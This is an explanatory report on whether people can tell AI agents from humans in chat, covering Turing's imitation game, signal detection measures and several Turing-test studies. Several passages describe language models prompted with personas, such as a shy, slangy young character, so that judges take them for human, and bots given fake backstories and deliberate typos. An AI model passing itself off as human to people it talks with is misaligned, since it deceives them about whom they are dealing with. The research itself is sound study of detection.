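# Telling AI agents from humans in conversation, and what it means for online trust

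## What it means to tell a machine from a person

Telling a machine from a person in conversation means deciding, from the exchange alone, whether the other party is a human or a computer program. For decades this was mostly a thought experiment. It became an everyday matter with large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce fluent writing, since almost anyone can now put one behind a chat window or a forum username. This raises the questions of whether people can tell the difference and what happens to trust online if they cannot.

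People can sometimes tell a machine from a person, depending on the model, the instructions its operator gave it, the judge, and whether the judge is looking for a machine. The instructions alone can reverse a result. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that people judged OpenAI's since-retired GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a real person, in 73 per cent of games when its instructions described a shy, slangy young character to play, but in only 36 per cent when they did not. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), people and the newer model GPT-5 were both asked to sort human answers from GPT-5's, and the model did far better. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), participants who had unknowingly worked with AI teammates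 did no better than guessing when the researchers questioned them afterwards.

In this report, the judge is the person or program that decides whether a witness is human or machine, and the witness is the human or machine being judged. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses and acts over many steps without a person writing each message. A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly, with or without a language model. Social bots are older than AI agents and were already spreading links to fake news around the American elections of 2010. The two categories overlap, but a shop's support assistant may be an AI agent without having a social media account, and a script that reposts links is a social bot even though it can't hold a conversation.

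### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game played by three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man by sending them questions and reading their typewritten answers. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be doing the same. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

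Turing's original test compares a machine with a man pretending to be a woman. If men fooled the interrogator in a third of games, a machine that did the same would have matched them, and Turing's wording doesn't require it to win half. Later in the paper, Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's place, so the machine competes against a man. The usual modern version is similar, with both witnesses trying to convince the judge that they are human.

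In a separate passage, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. People have often used this as a pass mark, but it is only a forecast for roughly the year 2000, and an interrogator who is right seven times in ten can still tell machines from people fairly well. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing's paper also leaves open whether the judges should be laypeople or experts, and what reward they should get for being right.

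Programs briefly passed for people long before language models existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, which searched a user's sentence for keywords and turned it back as a question, as a psychotherapist might. Some users believed that a person was answering. From 1991 to 2019 the Loebner Prize, a regular contest, rewarded the most humanlike program of the year. The first winner succeeded partly by imitating typing errors, and no program ever won the higher awards. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa writing in a second language, convinced 33 per cent of the judges at an event, and its supporters declared that it had passed the Turing test. That figure exceeds the 30 per cent error rate in Turing's forecast but is well below the 50 per cent expected if judges were guessing, and judges could attribute odd replies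 to the boy's age or second language. Jones and Bergen later used ELIZA as a baseline, and judges still took it for the human in 23 per cent of the five-minute games, in some cases because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

The Turing test measures how well typed words fit a judge's expectations of people, so passing it does not prove thought or consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could produce fitting words without understanding any of them. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and a judge doesn't need to answer it to find out whether they are chatting with a person or a machine.

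### Five different tasks

Claims that people can or cannot spot AI often rest on quite different tasks.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human or machine. This is closer to ordinary life than Turing's game, because people talking to a stranger online seldom have a human alongside for comparison. The test measures how often a machine fits the judge's own idea of what people are like. It cannot show by itself that machines and people are indistinguishable, because a judge who calls everybody human will call every machine human too. The rate at which judges accept machines must therefore be compared with the rate at which they accept real people. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test by Jones and Bergen in which judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance,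 but called real people human 67 per cent of the time.

In a three-party test, a judge talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human. A judge's tendency to trust everyone therefore doesn't help the machine, and random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen argue that this test supports a stronger conclusion than a two-party test. A machine chosen as the human half the time is indistinguishable from a person, whereas a good two-party score shows only that people easily mistake the machine for one. By that reasoning, a win rate of 73 per cent is strange, because judges who are wrong that often must be responding to a real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense such a model has failed a test of indistinguishability.

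The outcome of a test also depends on who takes part. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish, and the judges scored at chance. They treat the result as depending on both the imitator's fluency and the judges' ability to find questions that separate insiders from outsiders. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, where a model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who didn't climb might never have thought to ask about either. No three-party test reproduces the ordinary doubt about whether a machine is present at all, because the judge knows that there is exactly one.

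Most people who read an online thread never write in it. A judge who reads a finished transcript is in a similar position, because the judge sees only what the witness happened to say and cannot follow up a suspicious answer. Rathi and colleagues gave 500 transcripts of earlier two-party tests to 109 students, each of whom read 50. The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the people who had asked the questions. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups rather than from the task, since the questioners had arrived through social media and the readers were psychology undergraduates. Results from judging essays or reviews carry over to chat only loosely. For example, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested language models as detectors on documents that averaged 751 words, far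 more than a few chat messages provide.

Judging an account means looking at a profile and its posts, usually without exchanging a word with whoever runs it. This matters for deciding whom to follow or believe, but it reveals little about conversation, where the clues are different. The correct answers can also be less certain. Researchers who run a chat test know which witness is the machine because they put it there, but they often have to estimate whether an existing account is a bot. Kenny (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, asked people to classify 50 Twitter personas and used the agreement of two machine-learning models to estimate how likely each was to be a bot. Strictly speaking, the scores therefore measure how far people agree with those models.

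Noticing a machine unprompted is the hardest of these abilities to study. According to a long-standing account that Yan and colleagues draw on, people assume a fluent and responsive partner is human unless something triggers suspicion. Asking "was that a machine?" is itself a trigger. Yan and colleagues kept their participants unaware during the group work and only afterward offered them the answers "human", "AI" and "not sure". This design measures how well people can judge an encounter in retrospect when they had no warning. It doesn't measure how many had already wondered, which would require a record of the suspicions people voiced before anybody asked.

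If people who know that a machine is present and can ask it anything still cannot identify it, people who suspect nothing seem unlikely to do much better in short encounters with strangers. This inference is weaker for people who have known each other a long time, because they can draw on their shared history to ask questions that a stranger could not. It may also be weaker where money or reputation is at stake, since the judges in these experiments were mostly students and volunteers with little to lose by guessing wrong.

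### What "reliably" can mean

The claim that people cannot "reliably" tell a machine from a person can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that people cannot tell a machine from a person may mean that they do no better than chance on average. Over a large enough set of judgements, even a very small edge over chance will show. Getting 55 per cent right over 10,000 judgements is far better than luck would explain, yet it leaves 45 wrong answers in every hundred. Researchers call such an edge sensitivity and distinguish it from bias, a judge's general leaning towards one answer. Small experiments can miss a modest ability. Segersven and Henttonen collected 36 final verdicts, of which 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few, judges would have had to be right about two times in three for the result to stand out clearly from guessing.

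A much stricter standard is to be rarely wrong about any single case, which is what someone wants when judging one message from a stranger. A judge can avoid ever mistaking a machine for a person, or a person for a machine, by always giving the same answer, so this standard requires a low rate of both errors. Software now comes close on long texts. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the detection company Pangram Labs, report that Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. No group of human judges in the chat experiments above comes near that accuracy.

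"Reliably" may also mean right often enough to act on, and how often that is depends on the action. Someone who mistakenly hangs up on a suspected machine loses little, but a teacher who wrongly accuses a student may do real harm, so Desai and colleagues hold that any serious detector needs a false-accusation rate near zero. They recall a case from May 2026, when critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked the language model Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author still received the prize, after a finding of no misconduct.

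The reliability of an accusation also depends on the share of machines in the population. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of machines and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of people. Among 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are machines, this judge makes 80 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so more than half of the accused accounts belong to people. If 500 of the 1,000 are machines, the same judge makes 400 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so almost nine in ten accusations are correct.

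### Being human and being who one claims to be

Both players in Turing's opening game are human, and one of them lies about who he is. An interrogator could correctly judge that both are human and still lose. Sociologists have used the same format without machines for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. Segersven and Henttonen note that in one such study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

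Online, knowing whether you are talking to a human often doesn't tell you whether they are who they claim to be. A swindler who poses as a bank employee passes any test of being human. A company's AI agent that says it is an AI and names the company it works for would mislead nobody, even though it would fail the same test. For somebody deciding whether to send money, whether the claimed identity is true may well matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

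Telling a machine from a person also takes different evidence from identifying a particular person. Desai and colleagues tested language models on the two tasks separately. General habits of machine prose help a model detect AI writing, but its success at naming a human author depended on how much of that author's writing it had probably seen in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active users of the forum site Reddit. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, identified none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum concerned. People similarly recognise a friend by shared memories, which practice at spotting machines does not provide.

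Mixed authorship complicates both questions. A person may decide what to say and let a model phrase it, or write out in their own words what a model suggested. Desai and colleagues therefore scored the ideas and the prose of each document separately. The strongest models judged the prose least accurately when a model had written up a person's ideas, getting only about 80 per cent of such cases right. In conversation, a person may approve messages that an AI agent drafts, or occasionally step in on an account that software runs for most of the day. A judge limited to "human" or "machine" cannot answer correctly about such an account.

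## How a judge's ability and leanings are measured

Two hypothetical judges each hold 200 conversations, 100 with machines and 100 with people, and say after each one whether they were talking to a machine or a human. The first judge correctly identifies 60 of the machines but mistakes 40 of the people for machines. The second identifies only 22 machines but mistakes only 2 people for machines. Both are right in 120 of the 200 conversations, or 60 per cent. However, the second judge answers "human" 176 times and so misses 78 of the 100 machines. When this judge does answer "machine", the answer is correct 22 times out of 24.

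Accuracy cannot distinguish these judges because it combines how much difference a judge perceives between machines and people with how readily the judge says "machine". Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, measures the two separately. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses. The standard textbook is *Detection Theory* by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman.

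### Evidence, and how much of it a judge demands

The theory treats one of the two possibilities as a signal the judge is trying to detect. Here the signal is the machine, and each judgment has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Judge called a machine a machine | 60 | 22 |
| Miss | Judge called a machine human | 40 | 78 |
| False alarm | Judge called a human a machine | 40 | 2 |
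| Correct rejection | Judge called a human human | 60 | 98 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of machines that the judge calls machines. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of humans that the judge calls machines. The first judge has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.40, and the second has an H of 0.22 and an F of 0.02. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no further information.

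Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy night who hears a sound like footsteps, sees a faint outline, perhaps smells a trace of perfume, and thinks a person may be approaching. In the theory, the observer combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. For a judge in a chat, that number would be how machine-like the witness seems. It varies between conversations because some people write stiffly and some machines sound human. Over many conversations, the numbers for humans form one bell curve and the numbers for machines form another, usually with a higher average. The judge picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "machine" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

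Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a bell curve spreads. If the curves coincide, d′ is zero and the judge can only guess. A judge who becomes more suspicious moves the criterion to the left, which raises both H and F, but d′ stays the same because the peaks don't move.

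Nobody can see these curves directly, but H and F are enough to work out the distance. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

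A judge who catches 84 per cent of machines must have set the criterion one standard deviation to the left of the machine peak. Similarly, z(F) gives the criterion's distance from the human peak. Subtracting one distance from the other gives d′, the gap between the peaks, and averaging them locates the criterion relative to the midpoint. That location, c, measures bias and is zero for a judge with no leaning, positive for one who is reluctant to say "machine", and negative for one who says it readily. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the peaks are two standard deviations apart and the criterion is half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint. The hit rate is then 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate 31 per cent, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

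For the first of the two judges above, d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. For the second, d′ is 1.28 and c is 1.41. The second judge is therefore much better at telling machines from people, and scores no higher only because they demand so much evidence before calling anyone a machine. With the criterion at the midpoint, the second judge would be right 74 per cent of the time.

The distinction affects how to remedy poor detection. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their bias changes, so remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not help. If people overlook machines online because they never think of accusing anyone, a warning might be enough. But if they can't tell machines from people, a warning will only make them accuse more of both.

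Readers have to check each paper's conventions, because some authors omit the minus sign in c, and Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint. A paper's verbal description of a bias can also conflict with the measured criterion. Kenny found that people judging Twitter accounts had a criterion favouring "human", but concluded that they were more averse to mistaking bots for humans than the reverse, which would be expected to make them lean towards "bot".

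### Beta, and what to do with "not sure"

Some papers report bias as β (beta) instead of c. β is the height of the machine curve at the criterion divided by the height of the human curve at the same point. At a β of 1, evidence that only just reaches the criterion is equally likely to come from a machine or a person. Stanislaw and Todorov give its natural logarithm as ½[z(F)² − z(H)²], which multiplies out to a simpler form:

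ln β = d′ · c

If d′ is near zero, this product is also near zero for almost any value of c, so β is near 1. On the graph, the two curves nearly coincide, so their heights are nearly equal wherever the judge puts the criterion. When d′ is this small, a β close to 1 is therefore no evidence that the judge is unbiased.

Yan and colleagues, for example, report a β of 1.065 and describe it as a slight tendency towards "human". But the judges' d′ was only 0.117, and at that sensitivity even judges who called 84 per cent of all witnesses human would have a β of 1.12. The published hit and false-alarm rates, 0.317 and 0.276, give a c of about 0.54, which is a substantial leaning.

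Part of that leaning comes from how Yan and colleagues counted uncertain answers. Participants chose "not sure" in 257 of 1,572 judgements. The researchers write that they did not force these into either category, but they calculated their rates by dividing by all the judgements, including the uncertain ones. This gives "not sure" the same effect as "human". Their counts allow two other ways to calculate the rates.

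| Treatment of "not sure" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as "human" (as published) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Same as "machine" | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Changing how uncertain answers are treated hardly affects the estimate of ability, because participants were unsure about machines and humans almost equally often, but it changes the estimate of bias fivefold. Any claim about how strongly people presume that a partner is human should therefore state how uncertain answers were treated.

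Landy describes a way to keep such answers in the analysis. The judge answers on an ordered scale, from "sure it's not there" through "no idea" to "sure it is", and the researcher treats each step between neighbouring answers as a separate criterion with its own pair of H and F. Plotting all the pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is another measure of ability, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. This method works for "human", "not sure" and "machine" as long as people choose "not sure" because the evidence is middling, and not because they weren't paying attention.

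Graded answers, unlike yes-or-no answers, also make it possible to check the assumptions behind d′. The formula is free of bias only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the second condition particularly doubtful. It may well fail in chat, since human witnesses write in very different ways, while a hundred copies of one model with the same persona prompt could be much alike. d′ would then shift somewhat with the judge's criterion, and small differences in d′ between judges with different leanings would mean little.

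### Choosing between two witnesses

In a three-party test, the judge has two readings of the evidence, one for each witness, and picks the more machine-like witness as the machine. On average, the machine's reading exceeds the human's by d′. Both readings vary, however, so the gap between them varies more than either reading alone, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The judge is right whenever the gap is above zero. It follows that:

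d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

In a three-party test, an accuracy of 75 per cent gives a d′ of 1.41 × 0.67, or about 0.95, and an accuracy of 50 per cent gives zero. A judge of the same ability scores higher in this format than in a two-party test, because the judge can compare the machine with a human. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right 69 per cent of the time in a two-party test and 76 per cent of the time in a three-party test. The second figure is also the area under the judge's ROC curve. Researchers like to report this area partly because it is the share of machine-and-human pairs that the judge would get right.

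Not all papers make this conversion. Zhao and colleagues, whose judges chose between two written answers, calculated d′ as z(H) − z(F) and mention no division by √2. Their figures are therefore about 1.4 times as large as the equivalent two-party figures. For example, their d′ of 0.77 for human judges looking for GPT-5's answer corresponds to about 0.54.

Forced choices have their own bias, a preference for one position. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, c measures the tendency to pick the first answer over the second, not a presumption that writers are human. GPT-4 leaned strongly towards the first answer as the judge. Divenyi (2013), in *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs*, a post on a mailing list about hearing research, reproduces a passage from the second edition of the textbook *Detection Theory* which says that nobody can predict bias in one kind of task from bias in the other.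 A three-party result therefore can't show how trusting the same judges would be with a single stranger.

Accuracy can also fall below chance, which makes d′ negative. In small samples this may be bad luck, or a few people may have mixed up the answers. A clearly negative value over many judgements means judges detect a difference between humans and machines but mistake which is which. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent means judges were right 27 per cent of the time, a d′ of about −0.87. Waldmann and Göttert (1989), in *Response Bias in Below-Chance Performance*, suggest the example of eyewitnesses who pick an innocent person from a line-up because that person looks more like their idea of a criminal than the culprit does. Similarly, a chatbot can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a real human does.

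When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the human answer, its d′ was −1.11, because it tended to take the longer answer for the human one and the longer answers mostly came from GPT-4. Waldmann and Göttert give another reason to be careful with β in such cases, which is that its usual meaning reverses when a judge performs below chance. A judge who is reluctant to say "machine" then gets a β below 1, which normally indicates eagerness to say it.

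### When few of the accounts are machines

Experiments often use about equal numbers of machines and people, while a real forum may have far fewer machines. A smaller share of machines leaves d′ and c unchanged but makes accusations less trustworthy, even from an able judge. Suppose that 5 per cent of accounts are machines and that an unbiased judge has a d′ of 1, giving an H of 0.69 and an F of 0.31. Among 1,000 accounts, the judge correctly accuses about 35 of the 50 machines and wrongly accuses about 293 of the 950 people, so only about 10 per cent of the accusations are correct. Doubling d′ to 2 raises H to 0.84 and lowers F to 0.16, but still only about 22 per cent of the accusations are correct.

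Accuracy is a poor measure here too, since a judge who calls all 1,000 accounts human will be right about 95 per cent of them. A judge who still catches 69 per cent of machines would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.4 per cent for nine in ten accusations to be correct, which requires a d′ of more than 3.

A judge can also improve the odds by demanding more evidence. Landy derives the criterion that serves a judge best, given the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Measured from the midpoint, it is:

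best c = [ln(humans per machine) + ln(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

At a base rate of 5 per cent there are 19 humans for each machine. If both errors do equal harm, a judge with a d′ of 2 should adopt a c of about 1.5. This judge would catch roughly a third of the machines and accuse fewer than 1 per cent of the people, and about 71 per cent of the accusations would be correct. For a judge with a d′ of 1 the best c is 2.9, which means accusing almost nobody. A strong leaning towards "human" is therefore sensible when machines are rare and the evidence is weak. If overlooking a machine did 19 times as much harm as a false accusation, however, that would exactly offset the rarity of machines, and the judge should return to the midpoint, even though most accusations would then be wrong.

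Real judges respond to base rates. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges often met one machine after another because no other people were online. Their comments suggested that they had begun to expect another machine, so the researchers discarded every game in which the judge's last three witnesses had all been AI, which removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games. Only 793 of the 4,730 games they kept had a human witness. Landy reports that people typically move their criterion in the right direction when base rates or the consequences of errors change, but not far enough. If that holds for chat, judges who go from a half-machine experiment to a mostly human forum will probably still accuse too many people of being machines.

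### Perfect scores and short records

The formulas fail when a judge catches every machine or never accuses a human, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This is common when each judge has only a few conversations. Researchers generally assume that the judge would eventually have made a mistake, and adjust the figures. One method replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts and 1 to both the machine and human counts, even when no rate is 0 or 1.

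Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two methods by simulating judges whose true d′ was known. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true value, and when it erred it always underestimated d′. The 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction, sometimes badly. For simulated judges with a true d′ of 1 who said "signal" on 95 per cent of the trials without one, its estimates from 100 trials averaged only 0.56. The correction hardly matters with a reasonable number of trials and moderate rates. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in another 60, the log-linear rule moves d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

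When each person judges very few trials, the log-linear correction can dominate the result. Yan and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant to see whether some were good detectors, and concluded that all performed poorly. But participants made only two judgements each on average. For someone who judged one machine and one human, the correction allows a d′ of 1.35 if both answers are right, 0 if one is right, and −1.35 if both are wrong. A perfect detector would score 1.35, but so would one in four people who answered by tossing a coin. Scores this coarse cannot rule out a skilled minority, and finding one would take many judgements from each person.

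Zhao and colleagues' d′ values have a maximum for a similar reason. They calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, with four judgements for each order of presentation. After correction, a judge that is right every time on a pair gets an H of 0.9, an F of 0.1 and a d′ of 2.56. GPT-5's average d′ of about 2 as a judge is therefore closer to a perfect score than it looks.

### "No better than chance"

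Many papers conclude that people cannot detect machines because the judges' scores did not differ significantly from chance. A significance test gives the probability that pure guessing would produce a result at least as far from 50 per cent as the one observed. If that probability is above 5 per cent, researchers by custom do not reject guessing as an explanation, but this does not show that the judges were guessing. If judges are truly right 55 per cent of the time, an experiment with 100 independent judgements will fail to detect that ability about five times in six. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires nearly 800 judgements.

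Confidence intervals are more informative because they give the range of abilities that fit the data reasonably well. The 95 per cent interval for Yan and colleagues' d′ runs from −0.007 to 0.257. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but its upper end corresponds to judging about 57 per cent of machine-and-human pairs correctly in a three-party test. The data fit anything from no ability to a slight one, and rule out strong detection.

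Chance is also sometimes the wrong comparison. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses human witnesses as the control condition. The judges called GPT-4 "human" 54 per cent of the time and people "human" 67 per cent of the time. This gives an H of 0.46 and an F of 0.33, so d′ is about 0.34 and c about 0.27. As a group, the judges leaned towards "human" and were poor at telling GPT-4 from people, but their answers did separate the two, which could not have been known without the human witnesses.

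A second control guards against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a machine passes as human when the judges were merely bored or misunderstood the task. Such judges would fail to detect any machine. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. Judges called it human only 22 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. They could evidently detect a crude machine, so inattention alone can't explain why they did worse against GPT-4.

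Researchers can support a claim that judges cannot tell AI from humans by running an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a range of results that would show no ability large enough to matter, for example an accuracy between 45 and 55 per cent in a three-party test. They conclude that performance is equivalent to guessing only if the whole confidence interval (by convention the 90 per cent interval) falls inside that range. A small experiment has a wide interval and fails, so a lack of data is not mistaken for evidence that judges cannot tell. With limits of 45 and 55 per cent, judges who were purely guessing would need to make roughly 860 judgements for an 80 per cent chance of passing. Researchers have to set the limits before they see the data because the choice can change the conclusion. Yan and colleagues' result, for example, would count as equivalent to guessing with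 d′ limits of ±0.3 but not with limits of ±0.2.

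## Chat tests in which the judge knows one partner is a machine

Three-party games at the University of California San Diego provide the main evidence on whether people can pick out a modern language model when they know one is present. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported five-minute games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The version that *PNAS* published in May 2026 adds fifteen-minute games, which the researchers ran to answer the objection that five minutes is too short.

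### Five minutes and a split screen

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, for course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. The undergraduates' average age was 21 and the Prolific workers' was 39. Each person played eight rounds in random order, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge's screen showed two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. The judge wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and nobody could send two in a row. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their minds, judges chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They got no feedback between rounds. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

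The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also contained the rules given to human players, a description of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play the shy, slangy young character. GPT-4o, an older model, received only the basic prompt, and ELIZA was again included to check whether the judges were paying attention.

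Jones and Bergen picked the persona prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. Their main prediction was that judges would do no better than chance against either model when it used the persona prompt.

| Witness | Prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both | Judges' d′ |
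|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

The last column gives d′ values calculated for this report from Jones and Bergen's combined win rates, using the formula for a choice between two witnesses. The other d′ values below for three-party games were calculated the same way.

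Against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, the judges' d′ was almost as far from zero as against ELIZA, but in the wrong direction. On average, LLaMa with the persona prompt came closest to being indistinguishable from a person, but d′ against it was −0.53 for the Prolific workers and 0.16 for the undergraduates.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against all six witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared background helped, since one student can ask another about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. But the undergraduates also did better with all but one of the question types the researchers distinguished, so local knowledge may not be the whole explanation. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human over a fellow student in most games. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict who judged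 well.

For the longer games, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more Prolific workers, who played 396 games. Nobody could stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games (d′ = −0.32), LLaMa 56 per cent (d′ = −0.21) and ELIZA 17 per cent (d′ = 1.35).

### Earlier results

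Two-party tests had already suggested that people were poor at telling AI from humans, though better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026) describes Jones and Bergen's first experiment with GPT-4, in which judges accepted the model as human 49.7 per cent of the time with its best prompt, and real people 66 per cent of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.42, close to the 0.34 of their 2024 test.

GPT-4o, playing a persona, later reached 77 per cent in a two-party test. It won 21 per cent of its three-party games, where it had only the basic prompt and judges could compare it with a real person. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the prompt and how much from the format.

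In 2023, Jannai and colleagues launched a far bigger trial, an online game called Human or Not?. According to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million two-minute chats in the game's first month. The bots had backstories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game. Players were right 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. They must therefore have been right about humans more than 68 per cent of the time, which puts their d′ above 0.7.

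Two 2025 papers, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test*, by Restrepo Echavarría, and *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, by Temtsin and colleagues, report three-party tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. That is a d′ above 1.8, well above what Jones and Bergen's judges achieved even against ELIZA. This may be partly because a language model without a good persona is easier to recognise than ELIZA, whose rudeness helped it pass. But GPT-4o with the basic prompt won about a fifth of its games in San Diego, so the judges or the conditions probably differed as well.

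### A Finnish test, a hotel and a very large study

Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance. In May 2026, 66 people signed up through Tampere University's participant database, but only 36 finished.

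Each participant was both a judge and a human witness. A judge's question went to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared together so that judges couldn't use response speed as a clue. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which one they thought came from the human and rated their confidence. The researchers counted choices made with the lowest confidence as undecided. Of these 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. The final verdicts split just as evenly, contrary to the prediction. ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model in any of the tests described here, though it is older than the Claude and Gemini models that Desai and colleagues tested as detectors.

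Di Maio and colleagues tried a group format, the "Turing Hotel", which placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many humans were in a room, and afterwards everyone, including the AI agents, had to say which of the others were human. The agents ran on small models that anybody can download, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Of the 17 people, 13 had a background in computing.

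The human judges' accuracy of 72 per cent is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as all-or-nothing, with credit only for naming every human in the room and nobody else, and so puts chance at 12.5 per cent. But two other figures score each partner separately. Judges identified 66 per cent of the humans, and half of the partners they named as human were AI agents. If the accuracy figure also scores partners separately, the three figures are consistent only if about 28 per cent of the partners were human. A judge who called every partner an AI would then also have been right 72 per cent of the time. On this reading, the judges had some ability to tell humans from AI agents, with a d′ of about 1.1, but the models they faced were weak.

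In October 2026 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a much larger study. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, from captioning pictures to holding a conversation. Its conversation models are old for its date. They range from GPT-3 and the chatbot BlenderBot to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA 3.3. Most of the results were already in a 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

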